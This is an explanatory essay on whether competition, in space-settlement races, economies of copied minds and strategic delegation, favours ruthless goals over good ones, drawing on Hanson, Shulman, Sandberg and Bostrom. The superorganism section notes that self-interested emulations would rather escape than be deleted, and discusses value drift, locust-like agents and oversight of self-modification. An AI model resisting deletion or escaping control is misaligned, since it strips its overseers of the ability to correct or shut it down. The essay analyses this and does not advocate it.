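Colonists who have fallen far behind the front have little to gain from an average flight, so they prefer a risky one that might return them to it. Others send more seeds over shorter distances and devote more resources to watching, fighting and defence. Groups of colonists might cooperate along a narrow strip of territory leading up to the front, keeping outsiders away and preventing their own seeds from aiming at the same oasis.

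Hanson now thinks that regions far behind the front need not hold only wreckage and abandoned colonies. If a colony leaves a few settlers behind when it launches its seeds, they can give up the chase, develop what remains, and repopulate deserted oases nearby. Leaving a few behind puts a colony at very little disadvantage, so selection works against it only weakly. Travel takes so many resources that conquering a moderately developed oasis would not be worthwhile. What happens in these regions for a long time afterwards therefore depends on what the front-runners happened to want for the settlers they left.

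### Race first, spend later

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman turned this possibility into a general reply. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start settling an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost as competitive as the Locusts, because they could race at nearly full speed to the most distant galaxies within range before using resources to create happy lives.

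Shulman's first argument is that an instruction to eventually produce happy lives would add very little weight to a self-replicating probe. The probe already needs software, star maps and a vast library of technical knowledge. The instruction, which could be as simple as an order to obey later messages from home, might add a billionth to that data, and the data might be a small part of a probe that also carries engines, factories and shielding. Shulman guessed that the instruction might slow the probe by a trillionth. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind, a gap that light crosses in less than four days. Stray meteorites and uneven distances between stars would affect the race far more.

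Space is expanding, and distant galaxies are receding too fast for anyone ever to reach them. The race to settle space is therefore finite, so a tiny handicap need not be fatal, as it would be in an infinite race.

Shulman also expected much less mutation than in living things. Computers can compare several copies of a file and correct the odd one out. If three copies each have a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given position, a majority vote gets that position wrong only about three times in a trillion.

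Finally, he considered settlers burning resources for speed. They might dismantle whole solar systems to launch a rocket with a minute chance of catching up with the front, or take apart clusters of galaxies to build telescopes that help guide the settlers in the lead. If this increased speed, the Eudaimonians would do it too at first, because they would eventually have more resources to spend on good lives. But speed becomes less valuable as the universe fills up, and they would have no reason to burn the last oases they reached.

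The Eudaimonians keep their goal but change their conduct, and they eventually act on their inclinations again, which corresponds to reopening the reading rooms in the book-lover's case. By contrast, Bostrom's eudaimonic agents might have to suppress their inclinations forever, because he was considering a struggle with no fixed end.

Hanson largely agreed in the comments. He said a group that held much of the early frontier could hold much of what was left unburned, provided it first competed as hard as everyone else and used an oasis only once it was too far behind the frontier to matter. He added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that giving a probe self-control is easier than finding a patient human.

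Another commenter listed three other things that would have to go right. The Eudaimonian probes would have to avoid producing a mutant that had no interest in happiness and outran the others, captured oases would have to be easy to defend, and somebody would have to build probes for other people's happiness even though plain replicators were easier to make. On the last point, Shulman answered that launching the first seeds would take a huge effort, and that few people would rally behind a plan to fill the universe with locusts. That seems right about most people, but Hanson had pointed out that one or two colonists determined to win above all else may suffice if the race lasts for enough generations.

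Error correction only partly solves the problem of mutation, because it protects only the text of an instruction. A colony intelligent enough to build a civilisation might interpret "happy lives" differently after a million years of thought. It might also decide to replace the instruction, and a majority vote among copies would then preserve the replacement.

### How small the handicap has to be

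Simple geometry shows how much Shulman's trillionth matters. Suppose the two civilisations start 10 light-years apart and both try to settle everything within about 15 billion light-years, roughly the farthest anyone can ever reach. If they are equally fast, they split that region evenly. If one is slightly slower, the boundary between them forms a sphere around it, and the slower civilisation gets only what is inside.

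| Handicap in speed | Radius of the slower side's sphere | Its share of the reachable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 5 trillion light-years | 49.9% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 50 billion light-years | 44% |
| 1 in a billion | 5 billion light-years | 3% |
| 1 in 100 million | 500 million light-years | 0.003% |
| 1 in 100 | about 500 light-years | practically nothing |

Shulman's reply easily survives the handicap he had in mind. But anything that slows the Eudaimonians by even a billionth costs them nearly everything, and a 1% handicap confines them to a small part of one galaxy. (If the two start further apart, they can tolerate proportionally larger handicaps.)

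Starting late is dangerous too. If probes fly at nearly the speed of light, each year of delay cuts the share of places the late side reaches first by 5 percentage points. If the Eudaimonians start 10 years late, the Locusts' probes reach every place first, including the Eudaimonians' home. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks a race to launch probes could put people who want to reflect first at a disadvantage. A late starter can catch up only if it can fly faster than its rival. Over a billion light-years, flying faster by one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay.

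### What speed costs

The next table gives the energy needed to accelerate each kilogram of a probe to a given speed, measured in kilograms of matter turned entirely into energy. The figures leave out braking and the expansion of space.

| Speed as a fraction of light speed | Matter needed per kg of probe | Years to cross 1 billion light-years | Years saved by the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 kg | 1,111 million | – |
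| 0.99 | 6.1 kg | 1,010 million | 101 million |
| 0.999 | 21.4 kg | 1,001 million | 9.1 million |
| 0.9999 | 69.7 kg | 1,000.1 million | 0.9 million |

Each nine added to a ship's speed as a fraction of light speed (from 0.99 to 0.999, for example) takes more than three times as much energy as the previous nine and saves about a tenth as much travel time. A lone settler would therefore stop adding nines early, but in a race, arriving even 900,000 years sooner decides who gets the galaxy.

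*Space races* (Anders Sandberg, 2018) studies this contest in detail. If two groups leave the same place at the same time with the same technology, the richer group wins everywhere, because it can send identical probes to the same targets and make each slightly faster. The poorer group could concentrate all its resources on a few targets, but a richer rival that anticipated this could do the same and still win.

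A poorer group can still arrive first, however, if it gathers more resources before heading for the target. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources flies straight to a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. Its rival would take 361 years if it launched immediately, but by first settling nearby stars and pooling their resources, it arrives after 214 years. The richer group could have done this too, so flying straight to the target was a mistake.

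A probe's speed is also limited. A probe that brakes with its own engine has to carry fuel to do so. By Sandberg's formula, a probe braking from 87% of the speed of light would be 3.7 times as heavy as its payload with a perfect engine, but about 64,000 times as heavy with a fusion rocket. Dust grains would also hit the probe with explosive force. At 99.7% of the speed of light, the thin gas between the stars would heat a metre-wide cube to the melting point of iron, though a long, narrow probe could go faster. Once all competitors have reached the speed limit, none of them gains anything by burning another star for fuel.

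Reaching the speed ceiling takes few resources on this scale. A single solar system contains enough mass and energy to send at least 5,000 tonnes of probes towards every star in the reachable universe at 96% of the speed of light. Sandberg also considers an extreme ceiling, the speed at which collisions between the probe and the background radiation left over from the Big Bang would start to produce new particles. Launching a fleet that fast would take the resources of perhaps 100 million solar systems, out of some 10 billion trillion stars. He concludes that the pursuit of speed alone would waste very little.

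This supports Shulman's argument, because the Locusts gain nothing from wanting the top speed more if the Eudaimonians can reach it too. Sandberg's long flights also weaken Hanson's selection effect, which needs many generations of short hops, because they let a settler reach every star in a galaxy in one or two hops.

### When burning buys more than speed

Sandberg allows two exceptions, and in both the settlers compete by launching more probes. The first is a dangerous route, where the number of probes needed to get one through rises exponentially with distance. A flight ten times as long as a probe typically survives needs about 22,000 probes, and a flight twice that length needs 485 million. The second is a race in which all the rivals travel at the speed limit and luck decides who arrives first. Each extra probe then improves a settler's chance of winning, so settlers could use up any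 amount of matter on probes.

The computer scientist Wei Dai defends Hanson's bleaker picture on similar grounds in the forum thread *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. In his toy model, two players each own half of a galaxy and can burn any part of it to compete for a second galaxy, which they then split in proportion to what each has burned. If one player burns half of what it has, the other's best choice is to do the same. Each then ends up with three-quarters of a galaxy. If they had agreed to share the second galaxy equally and burn nothing, each would have had a whole galaxy.

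This is negative-sum competition, in which everyone does worse than under an available agreement. If both players want to do something with the matter, they have a reason to make that agreement. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out in a 2025 talk that this holds even for an AI that cares only about making paperclips, because it can't make paperclips from a burned galaxy. Agents with locust values have no such reason, because they value only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible and so gain nothing from saving a galaxy. Carlsmith imagines locusts that burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and he counts such values among several ways in which goodness might compete badly.

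If a locust replaces one of Dai's players, it burns its entire half-galaxy. The other player does best by burning about 0.21 of a galaxy, which leaves it 0.29 at home and wins it 0.29 of the new one. It could take half of the new galaxy by matching the locust, but then it would have nothing left at home and would be worse off overall. So in a contest over a single galaxy, the player does better by letting the locust take the larger share.

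When a long row of galaxies lies ahead, winning each one provides resources for the next contest. A patient player would then burn much more at the start and stop only near the end, as Shulman recommends. This strategy might let the Eudaimonians keep their share of what survives against the locusts, but if burning works, most of what they passed through would be gone.

Greenblatt doubts that burning more resources wins much more territory. His tentative best guess is that a tiny fraction of one's resources can send an enormous number of probes at nearly top speed. Dai replies that if probes can only cross limited distances, and if settlers can turn a star into energy quickly, colonies in the middle will always have tempting new targets within range. Sandberg's figures support Greenblatt on speed. The benefit of sending more probes depends on whether a thousandth probe still improves the chance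 of arriving first, which nobody has settled.

### Holding on to a captured system

Shulman's settlers finish claiming resources long before they finish using them, so they have to defend what they have claimed. Like Hanson, Sandberg expects defenders to have the advantage. Defenders who can turn matter into energy can threaten to destroy a system rather than surrender it, and an invader who wants the resources would then have used up resources on the trip and gained nothing. The threat doesn't deter an invader who is happy to see the system destroyed.

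Shulman suggested that if defence turned out to be hard, the Eudaimonians could at least use up their resources quickly on computation, presumably running happy minds as software. This could be far worse than saving the resources for later, because computing takes less energy in a colder universe. Sandberg puts the possible loss from using resources too early at a factor of 10^30.

Greenblatt made the best-known estimate of the total damage in a comment on Carlsmith's talk, writing that leaving locusts completely unrestrained might lose about 20% of the value of the future in expectation. He gives an 80% chance that whoever reaches resources first can easily defend them, and seems to treat the remaining 20% as close to a total loss. The figure is therefore a probability of disaster, not a prediction that locusts will consume a fifth of all resources. Another participant in these debates used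 to think Hanson was probably right that uncoordinated settlement would waste most of a galaxy's resources, but now gives that about a 30% chance. Both numbers are informed guesses, not results of a calculation of the whole contest.

Greenblatt himself points out a weakness in the argument that defence is easy. The most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge attacks. Settlers who wanted to be safe from rivals might have to build smaller structures and permanently accept lower efficiency.

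He treats vacuum decay separately. This hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. He thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that agents in our universe could cause it. Most agents would have no reason to try, since causing it would gain them no resources, but even a small power might be able to do it. Guarding one's own star would not help, so somebody would have to police every settled system, including those so far away that an order would take millions of years to arrive.

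## An economy of copied minds

A race across space would take millions of years to determine which goals prevail, but if minds could run as software, competition on Earth might determine this within months.

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes how an economy of copied minds could begin. Engineers take a brain apart, record each small unit, such as a synapse, and how the units connect, then run a model of the whole brain on a computer. If the model of each unit is accurate enough, the program will talk, plan and work as the original person did, even if nobody understands how the brain produces thought. Hanson called such a program an upload, and later an "em", short for emulation. People disagree about whether an upload would feel anything, but it would behave as though it did.

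Parents and schools need about two decades to produce a human lawyer, but a factory that had a copy of one uploaded lawyer could produce another as soon as it had built a computer to run it.

### Wages fall to the cost of hardware

Hanson asks us to imagine an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. When somebody offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if the copy would earn enough to have a life worth living. The copy could even borrow the money for its own computer and repay it from its wages. She keeps agreeing as long as lawyers earn more than her minimum, and every new lawyer pushes the wage down. Most uploads might refuse, but a few willing ones can supply the whole market. Contract lawyers then earn about the least that any competent upload will accept, and a large fraction of them are copies of the same woman.

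Hanson told Gizmodo what the wage for each type of job would fall to:

wage = cost of running the hardware + (cost of training ÷ number of trained copies) + whatever extra it takes to get two good workers to compete for the job

If training costs $1 million and a million copies share the cost, each copy has to earn back only $1. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that once 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, almost all wages will be within about four times the cost of the hardware and its supporting utilities.

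Average income rises only if output grows faster than population. It has done so for two centuries, which Bostrom attributes to two temporary facts: people want far fewer children than they could support, and human reproduction is slow. Minds that can be copied reproduce quickly, and a few that want many copies are enough to make the population grow rapidly. Suppose income per head starts at 1,000 times subsistence, the economy doubles every two weeks, and the upload population doubles every day. Income per head would reach subsistence in under 11 days. A welfare system that guaranteed every copy an income would quickly go bankrupt. Settling space wouldn't help for long either, because even settlers travelling at the speed of light would gain resources more slowly than a population that keeps doubling would grow.

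Suppose the book-lover is now an upload living on wages. It reads for one hour in ten, so it has to pay for ten hours of computing with nine hours' work. It therefore needs to earn 11% more per working hour than a rival that never reads. Once the wage has fallen to what the rival needs, the book-lover has to give up reading, or it can't pay for the computing it runs on.

Workers would still have some leisure because it makes them more productive. Hanson expects ems to work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience and to relax in beautiful virtual surroundings, without hunger, pain or sickness. They would be poor only in that they would spend almost all their earnings on staying in existence and doing their jobs.

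In a passage that Econlib reproduces, Hanson says the wage forecast assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and that ems haven't organised to avoid competing with one another. The first assumption seems safe because only a few ems need to be willing. The second could fail if governments limited copying, but a country that did so alone would lose business to countries that didn't.

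Hanson also assumed that uploads would arrive while AI was less than halfway to human ability. AI has since advanced much faster than brain scanning, so uploads now look unlikely to come first. But the same economics applies to any worker that its owner can copy. Epoch AI, a research institute, makes a similar argument about AI that could do people's jobs. Technical progress might keep human wages up for a while, but as progress slows, scarce land and energy could well push wages below subsistence.

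### Owners lose more slowly

Low wages transfer the surplus to whoever owns the computers, land and power stations, and Hanson expects total wealth to rise enormously. If the book-lover owned a data centre, it could live on the income and spend its time reading.

But owners compete too. Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, summarises a 1992 paper by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley on which investors' share of wealth grows over time. These investors are as patient as possible, hold the most accurate beliefs, and value each doubling of their wealth equally, which stops them from betting everything on one good gamble. Suppose two owners start with equal fortunes and earn 5% a round, but one spends a fifth of its earnings on books. After 100 rounds, that owner holds 28% of their combined wealth, and after 500 rounds less than 1%, although it is far richer than when it started.

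Bostrom's two senses of "outcompeted" therefore apply to different uploads in the same economy. Those who live on wages die out, and those who own property keep a shrinking share for as long as nobody takes it from them. Rivals who had grown immensely powerful could rob the eudaimonic owners openly or persuade governments to pass laws that favour the rivals. The eudaimonic owners could try the same, but Bostrom expects them to lose more than they took because they'd be less productive.

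### Bostrom's two futures

In the first of Bostrom's two scenarios, uploads save money by renting skills. An upload that does its accounts once a month doesn't need to know arithmetic, so it hires a module from a specialist firm. Later it hires a language module, and finally an executive module that scans its goals and manages its assets to fulfil them. Modules built to a common standard work together more easily, which puts pressure on everyone to standardise. An upload that still does its own arithmetic is pursuing a hobby, and its costs are higher than they need to be.

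Eventually there may be only single modules and vast colonies of modules, with nothing organised like a human mind, and Bostrom fears that none of them would be conscious. We don't usually think that a company has feelings beyond those of the people in it, or that deleting a piece of code wrongs it. An economy consisting only of such things could be rich and inventive without containing anyone able to enjoy it.

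This could happen even if the upload's goals never changed and the executive module kept pursuing them faithfully. If the upload had wanted its heirs to own a galaxy, they might come to own one. If it had wanted to enjoy music, the module would keep buying concert tickets, but there would be nobody to enjoy the music.

Bostrom doesn't predict this outcome. A mathematics module might have to fit a language module so closely that the most efficient bundle is roughly a human mind. He argues only that human minds may be the best design just for human brains, whose parts nobody can copy or reconnect at will, and that we have no strong reason to expect it to win once those limits are gone. The scenario also requires the most efficient bundles to lack consciousness. Nobody knows what consciousness depends on, so it's hard to say how likely that is.

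In the second scenario, everyone stays conscious, but their lives are miserable or merely dull. Humour, love, games and art helped our ancestors survive and have children, but in an economy of uploads the most competitive way to live might be to work nonstop on tiny improvements to some measure of output.

Play might survive even there as a form of advertising. A peacock's otherwise useless tail advertises its health, because only a healthy peacock can grow one, and an upload might likewise write poetry to show off its abilities. Bostrom gives three reasons that weaken this hope, though they don't rule it out. First, much display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads don't need mates. Second, an upload could show its quality with fewer resources by letting an auditor inspect its mind, much as lenders now rely more on bank statements than on Rolex watches. Third, some wasteful displays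 have no value in themselves. The Kwakiutl of north-western America, for example, destroyed great quantities of wealth when chiefs competed for prestige.

Endless work doesn't have to be unpleasant, either. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, Bostrom (2014) warns against judging an upload's life by how we would feel if we had to work constantly and never saw our families again. Assadi suggests that digital minds might become better workers by enjoying their work more or by growing more afraid of doing it badly. An employer who measured only output would have no reason to prefer enjoyment to fear.

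The values of an em economy depend partly on who gets copied. Hanson told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans, roughly one person in 25 million. Bryan Caplan, an economist writing for Econlib (2016), asked why employers wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson also expects workaholics, but he thinks they'd tend to be married, religious and agreeable, and as exceptional as Olympic champions. Either way, employers who can pick one person in 25 million can fill an economy with very unusual values without changing anyone's mind.

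### Surrender in advance

Bostrom suggests that eudaimonic powers might cut back on the activities they value before a rival beats them. This matters more in an economy of uploads, because the number of uploads can double in days. A state that taxes its uploads to pay for concerts might cancel the concerts while it is still stronger than a rival that holds none.

Cancelling concerts makes sense if the state will be able to hold them again once the contest is over. It is then an investment, like that of Shulman's Eudaimonians, who race first and enjoy themselves later. It may also make sense if a conqueror would do something worse than ban concerts. But if the contest will never end and concerts are all the state cares about, it gains nothing by giving them up and would do better to hold them until it is conquered. Foresight therefore leads an agent to give up its aims early only if it also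 hopes to return to them or wants to survive for some other reason.

### Why descendants might become the goal

Hanson extends the argument in *On Evolved Values* (Overcoming Bias, 2021). Selection favours creatures that behave as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted as many descendants as possible in the long run. Humans do this imperfectly, through a mix of habits and desires, such as wanting sex, status and sweet food. These work badly when circumstances change, as contraception has shown. A creature that knew it wanted descendants could work out how to have them in any surroundings. Hanson therefore expects that with enough evolution our descendants, biological or artificial, will value having descendants directly. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

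Hanson thinks social rules wouldn't change the prediction. If mobs punish anyone who breaks their norms, selection favours people who please mobs. If a democratic world government decides who may reproduce, selection favours people who are good at influencing that government. Hanson also warns against mistaking the spread of one's projects for evolutionary success. Someone who persuades the world to use more purple is still losing in evolutionary terms if the traits that made them promote purple are becoming rarer, and in time purple will decline too.

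The only way out he sees is to stop evolution or slow it drastically. That would take a strong government over all of civilisation, and he thinks it would not be worth the resulting stagnation. In a note added later, he allows that there may be several stable outcomes, and that in some of them maximising reproduction also happens to serve other values, though such an outcome might be hard to maintain.

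The prediction is more reliable about behaviour than about goals. Like Shulman's Eudaimonians, an agent that wants its descendants to fill the galaxy with music once the race is over can multiply almost as single-mindedly as one that only wants descendants. Selection therefore barely favours one over the other until the race ends.

### What Hansson and Stuart proved

Hanson's 1994 article drew on an economic model by Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart. In *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990), they asked which preferences would survive if families passed them on and population adjusted to the available resources.

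A simple case shows why population ends up as high as the environment allows. Suppose two kinds of family share a valley. One kind raises just enough children to replace itself when there are 100 people per square kilometre, and the other can still do so at 110. When the density reaches 105, the first kind shrinks and the second keeps growing. Eventually only the second kind is left, at 110. Any new kind that could replace itself at 111 would then displace the second.

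More surprisingly, the surviving agents in the model follow what economists call the golden rule, which means they save the amount that gives every generation the highest sustainable consumption. If they save too little, their descendants have too few tools, and if they save too much, too much of their income goes into maintaining tools. In a textbook economy where doubling each worker's equipment raises output by about a quarter, the best saving rate is a third of income. Saving 10% would eventually give families 74% of the highest sustainable consumption, and saving 60% would give them 80%. Agents who follow the rule behave as if they cared about the wellbeing of each future generation as much as their own.

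So selection in this model produces hard-working parents who care remarkably about posterity, rather than locusts. This result depends on several assumptions, some of which fit uploads better than others.

One assumption of the model, as Collins (2011) points out in *Consumption and fitness*, is that consumption goes with reproductive success. That is reasonable for farmers, whose children are more likely to survive if they eat well. But an upload needs electricity and computing time to make more copies, and going to concerts leads to more copies only if it makes the upload work better. Without the link between living well and multiplying, the model gives no reason to expect that future generations will live well.

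Collins adds that the savings must be safe from theft. Uploads might have more to fear from theft than farmers, because a thief could steal the upload itself along with its savings. Hanson warned in 1994 that if pirates stole a single copy of an upload, millions of its copies might end up enslaved.

The model also leaves out sex. A child carries only half of each parent's genes, which reduces the evolutionary reward for saving on its behalf. Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), included this and found that people should value benefits about half as much for each generation they have to wait, or about 2% less per year. An exact copy inherits everything, so this discount disappears. Hanson therefore predicted in 1997 that the future would belong to very patient, cautious agents who reproduce without sex. However, Robson and Samuelson show in *The Evolution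 of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (2009) that selection favours more impatience when survival is subject to uncertainty that affects everyone at once, such as the risk of a shared disaster.

Finally, the result describes the end point of selection, which people haven't reached. Collins (2013) notes in *Natural selection and saving* that rich Western countries save well below the golden rule. Hanson and Bostrom see this as expected in a species whose environment has changed too fast for its desires to adapt. Uploads' desires could adapt much faster if technology and institutions stayed the same for long enough.

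### Does exact copying stop the process?

The error correction that Shulman proposed for space probes would work for uploads too. Bostrom adds that designers could encrypt a machine's control system so that any random change would almost certainly destroy it instead of creating a mutant.

These measures stop copying errors, but minds can differ for other reasons. The starting population would almost certainly include some minds eager to copy themselves. Modules that behave well separately may behave unexpectedly when combined. New abilities can have side effects on what a mind wants. Ordinary experience changes people too, so identical copies begin to diverge as soon as their experiences differ.

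A society could prevent all this by banning enhancement, experiments and social change, but Bostrom thinks such a static world would be bad in itself. He suggests a milder remedy called a safety pact. Before modifying itself, an upload gives a trusted agent, perhaps a copy of its present self, the power to reverse the change if the original would not have approved of the result. The pact can protect an agent from its own bad changes if the overseer can recognise them, but it does nothing about other agents who never sign one.

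### Superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition itself might reward stable goals. He used "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, much as worker bees do for the hive.

A superorganism's main advantage comes from deleting workers. Human productivity varies greatly with tiredness, boredom and distraction. A superorganism can save an emulation at its most productive, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy when the job is done, freeing the computer for a fresh one. Shulman thinks this could increase output severalfold. A self-interested emulation would rather escape than be deleted, so it can't compete in this way.

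The same routine also prevents drift. If a working emulation has a 1-in-10,000 chance each day of permanently changing its loyalties, the chance that it changes them within 50 years is about 84%. If each copy instead starts in the morning from the same saved state and ends that evening, its chance of changing them is at most 1 in 10,000, and any new loyalties end when it does. The superorganism can also test the saved state at length in staged situations before making a million copies.

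Superorganisms would have other strengths. They could try different kinds of training on thousands of copies and keep only the best result. They could also limit how much of their own labour they sold, keeping profits that competing individuals would lose. In war they could accept terrible losses. Shulman imagines a first strike in which the attacker destroys the enemy but loses 90% of its own population. Self-interested people would consider this a catastrophe, but a superorganism whose hardware doubled every two weeks would recover within seven weeks.

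Ordinary people could start a group of copies that accept deletion. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone with that view might see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future selves would want its copies to care about one another, because all of them would be its future selves.

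Hanson disagrees in *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias). He points out that shared values become rarer as groups get larger, and are stronger within a firm than within a nation. A large mind may not store its values in a separate file that's easy to copy and check, and parts that adapt to different jobs may come to want different things. Restarting everyone from one central mind would hold back innovation, because it may be impossible to merge what a million specialised copies have learned. He also argues that property rights and contracts can provide most of the gains. For example, an em could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for itself.

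Hanson and Shulman both expect copies of the same trained worker to cooperate unusually well, but they disagree about how far this extends. The disagreement is mainly about learning, since a copy that will vanish by evening suits an hour-long job that teaches nothing but not one that rewards years of experience. Hanson's own forecast partly supports Shulman. In *The Age of Em*, short-lived copies, which Hanson calls spurs, do most of the work because they cut costs by a factor of two or three. Most workers would then have little time to change their minds. Drift would be a problem mainly for the longer-lived minds the spurs were copied from, which would be far fewer and easier to watch.

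Competition might therefore favour agents that keep their goals, but it wouldn't favour any particular goal. A superorganism devoted to music would still have to compete with one devoted to growth, and its best hope would again be to compete first and put off the music. Superorganisms would be unusually good at waiting, because the mind that eventually enjoyed the music could be a copy of the one that decided to wait.

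Shulman didn't think superorganisms would be safe from change. If a small gain in productivity let one expand enormously, while falling behind could push it below subsistence, each would be under pressure to try riskier alterations to its members' minds. Some alterations would raise output but also the risk of insanity or new values, and competitors might have to adopt them anyway. After many such changes, the population could be one that earlier generations would have considered worthless. He concluded that the best protection might be to choose the first emulations for their character, and to test and train them before copying began. But the kindest candidates may not be the most productive, and whoever pays for the first scans will have a reason to prefer the productive ones.

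## Appointing a more ruthless delegate

A sponsor who scans a productive mind instead of a kind one gets more work for the money. But an agent can also gain by handing power to somebody who is no more capable than itself and wants something else, because rivals behave differently once they know whom they are facing. If the book-lover's manager cares only about market share, competitors may stay out of the market, and the book-lover may have more money for books.

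### Binding oneself

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling studied how people bargain when each side watches the other and considers what its own actions will lead the other to expect. In one of his examples, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so wouldn't convince the seller, since any buyer would say it. So he makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, and he can prove this to the seller. If the seller prefers $16,000 to no sale, he will accept that price.

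The buyer gains by making some of his own options worse, without changing what he wants. Another method is to send someone with different incentives. Schelling observed that a private motorist can't threaten to sue as effectively as an insurance company. A lawsuit may well cost the motorist more than the dent in the car, but the company has to protect its reputation for later claims, so the other side takes its threat more seriously.

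Governments have considered giving control of nuclear weapons to people more willing to use them. Isegoria's blog post *Nations have been known to bluff* reproduces a passage in which Schelling discusses proposals to give German troops direct control of such weapons. The argument was that German troops would be less reluctant than American troops to use the weapons early in a war, and that Soviet leaders knew this. Schelling saw a similar motive behind proposals to let military commanders decide for themselves whether to use nuclear weapons, which would replace civilian hesitancy with military boldness, or at least appear to the enemy to do so. Appointing people more willing to fight than the government could keep the peace by convincing the enemy not to attack, but if the enemy attacked anyway, those people might start a nuclear war that the government would have avoided.

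### Two owners and their managers

The economist John Vickers built a model of this kind of delegation in 1985. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) and *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) present similar models. In these models every owner wants profit, but each first decides what to reward a manager for. The managers, who know one another's incentives, then choose how much to produce or what price to charge.

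Take two firms that sell the same product. The price exceeds the cost of making a unit by 30 minus the firms' total output. If the first firm makes x units and the second makes y, then

first owner's profit = x × (30 − x − y)

A manager who wants only profit chooses the x that maximizes this product. Its factors, x and 30 − y − x, always add up to 30 − y, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. The manager therefore makes x = (30 − y)/2 units. If both managers do this, each makes 10 units at a margin of 10 per unit, and each owner earns 100.

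Now the first owner appoints a manager who acts as if the unit cost were 6 lower. A bonus of 6 for every unit would have this effect on an ordinary manager, and it need not cost the owner anything if the basic salary is lower to match. (Vickers's managers care about output as well as profit in just this way. Fershtman and Judd's owners reward a mixture of profit and sales revenue. If a unit costs 10 to make, a mixture of 40% profit and 60% revenue leads the manager to count only 4 of the 10 as a cost.)

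The aggressive manager maximises x × (36 − x − y), and so makes x = (36 − y)/2 units. The rival's manager still follows y = (30 − x)/2. Both equations hold only if x is 14 and y is 8. The margin is then 30 − 22 = 8, so the first owner earns 14 × 8 = 112 and the second earns 8 × 8 = 64.

If both owners appoint aggressive managers, each firm makes 12 units, the margin falls to 6, and each owner earns 72. In the table below, the first owner's profit comes first:

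| | Second owner appoints a profit-seeker | Second owner appoints an aggressive manager |
|---|---|---|
| First owner appoints a profit-seeker | 100, 100 | 64, 112 |
| First owner appoints an aggressive manager | 112, 64 | 72, 72 |

If the second owner appoints a profit-seeker, the first earns 112 with an aggressive manager and 100 with a profit-seeker. If the second appoints an aggressive manager, the first earns 72 with an aggressive manager and 64 with a profit-seeker. The second owner faces the same choice, so both appoint aggressive managers and earn 72 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each would have earned 100 if both had appointed profit-seekers.

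The first owner gains only because the rival's manager expects the aggressive manager to flood the market and so cuts output from 10 units to 8. The aggressive manager is no better at running a factory than the profit-seeker.

If owners can choose any degree of aggression, they still end up at 6, where each owner's choice is the best response to the other's. An owner facing a profit-seeker would choose 7.5 and earn 112.5, but the more aggressive the rival's manager already is, the less an owner gains from matching him. Neither owner wants a manager who cares only about output, because he would sell at a loss. In this model, competition between owners makes the delegates more ruthless than the owners, but doesn't bring them close to locust values. Fershtman and Judd also found that owners distort their managers' incentives less when they are uncertain about costs, and more when the two firms'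 costs tend to move together.

When firms compete on price, an owner earns the most by appointing a gentle delegate. Suppose two firms make slightly different products at no cost. Each sells 24 units, minus 2 for every dollar of its own price, plus 1 for every dollar its rival charges. Two profit-seeking managers charge $8 and earn $128 each. If one owner appoints a manager who acts as if each unit cost $1.50, that manager charges $8.80, the rival raises its price to $8.20 in response, and the owner earns about $128.50. If both owners appoint such managers, they charge $9 and earn $135 each.

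Fershtman and Judd found this pattern for price competition between differentiated products. According to Sklivas, delegation makes firms that choose quantities behave more like perfect competitors, and firms that choose prices behave more like a cartel. The difference comes from how rivals respond. If a firm is expected to raise its output, its rival produces less, so aggression benefits the firm, but if it cuts its prices, its rival cuts prices too. Competition therefore rewards ruthless delegates only where rivals respond to aggression by backing down.

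### What rivals have to see

The first owner's gain depends on the rival's manager knowing about the bonus. If he doesn't, he expects an ordinary competitor and makes 10 units. The aggressive manager then makes 13, the margin is 7, and the owner earns 91 instead of 100. A monopolist would also lose by appointing an aggressive manager, who would make 18 units instead of 15 and earn 216 instead of 225. A singleton with world control would therefore not have this reason to appoint anyone more ruthless than itself.

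The rival also has to believe that the owner will not overrule the manager. Once the rival has settled on 8 units, the first owner would earn more by holding the aggressive manager back to 11 units, which would earn 121. A rival who suspects that the owner will quietly do this has less reason to cut output. Many contracts are private, and owners can renegotiate them, so the effect may well be weak in real markets. *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000) tested a model of this kind by estimating how profits and sales affected managers' pay. The results did not confirm the model's predictions, and the effects varied considerably between firms and industries.

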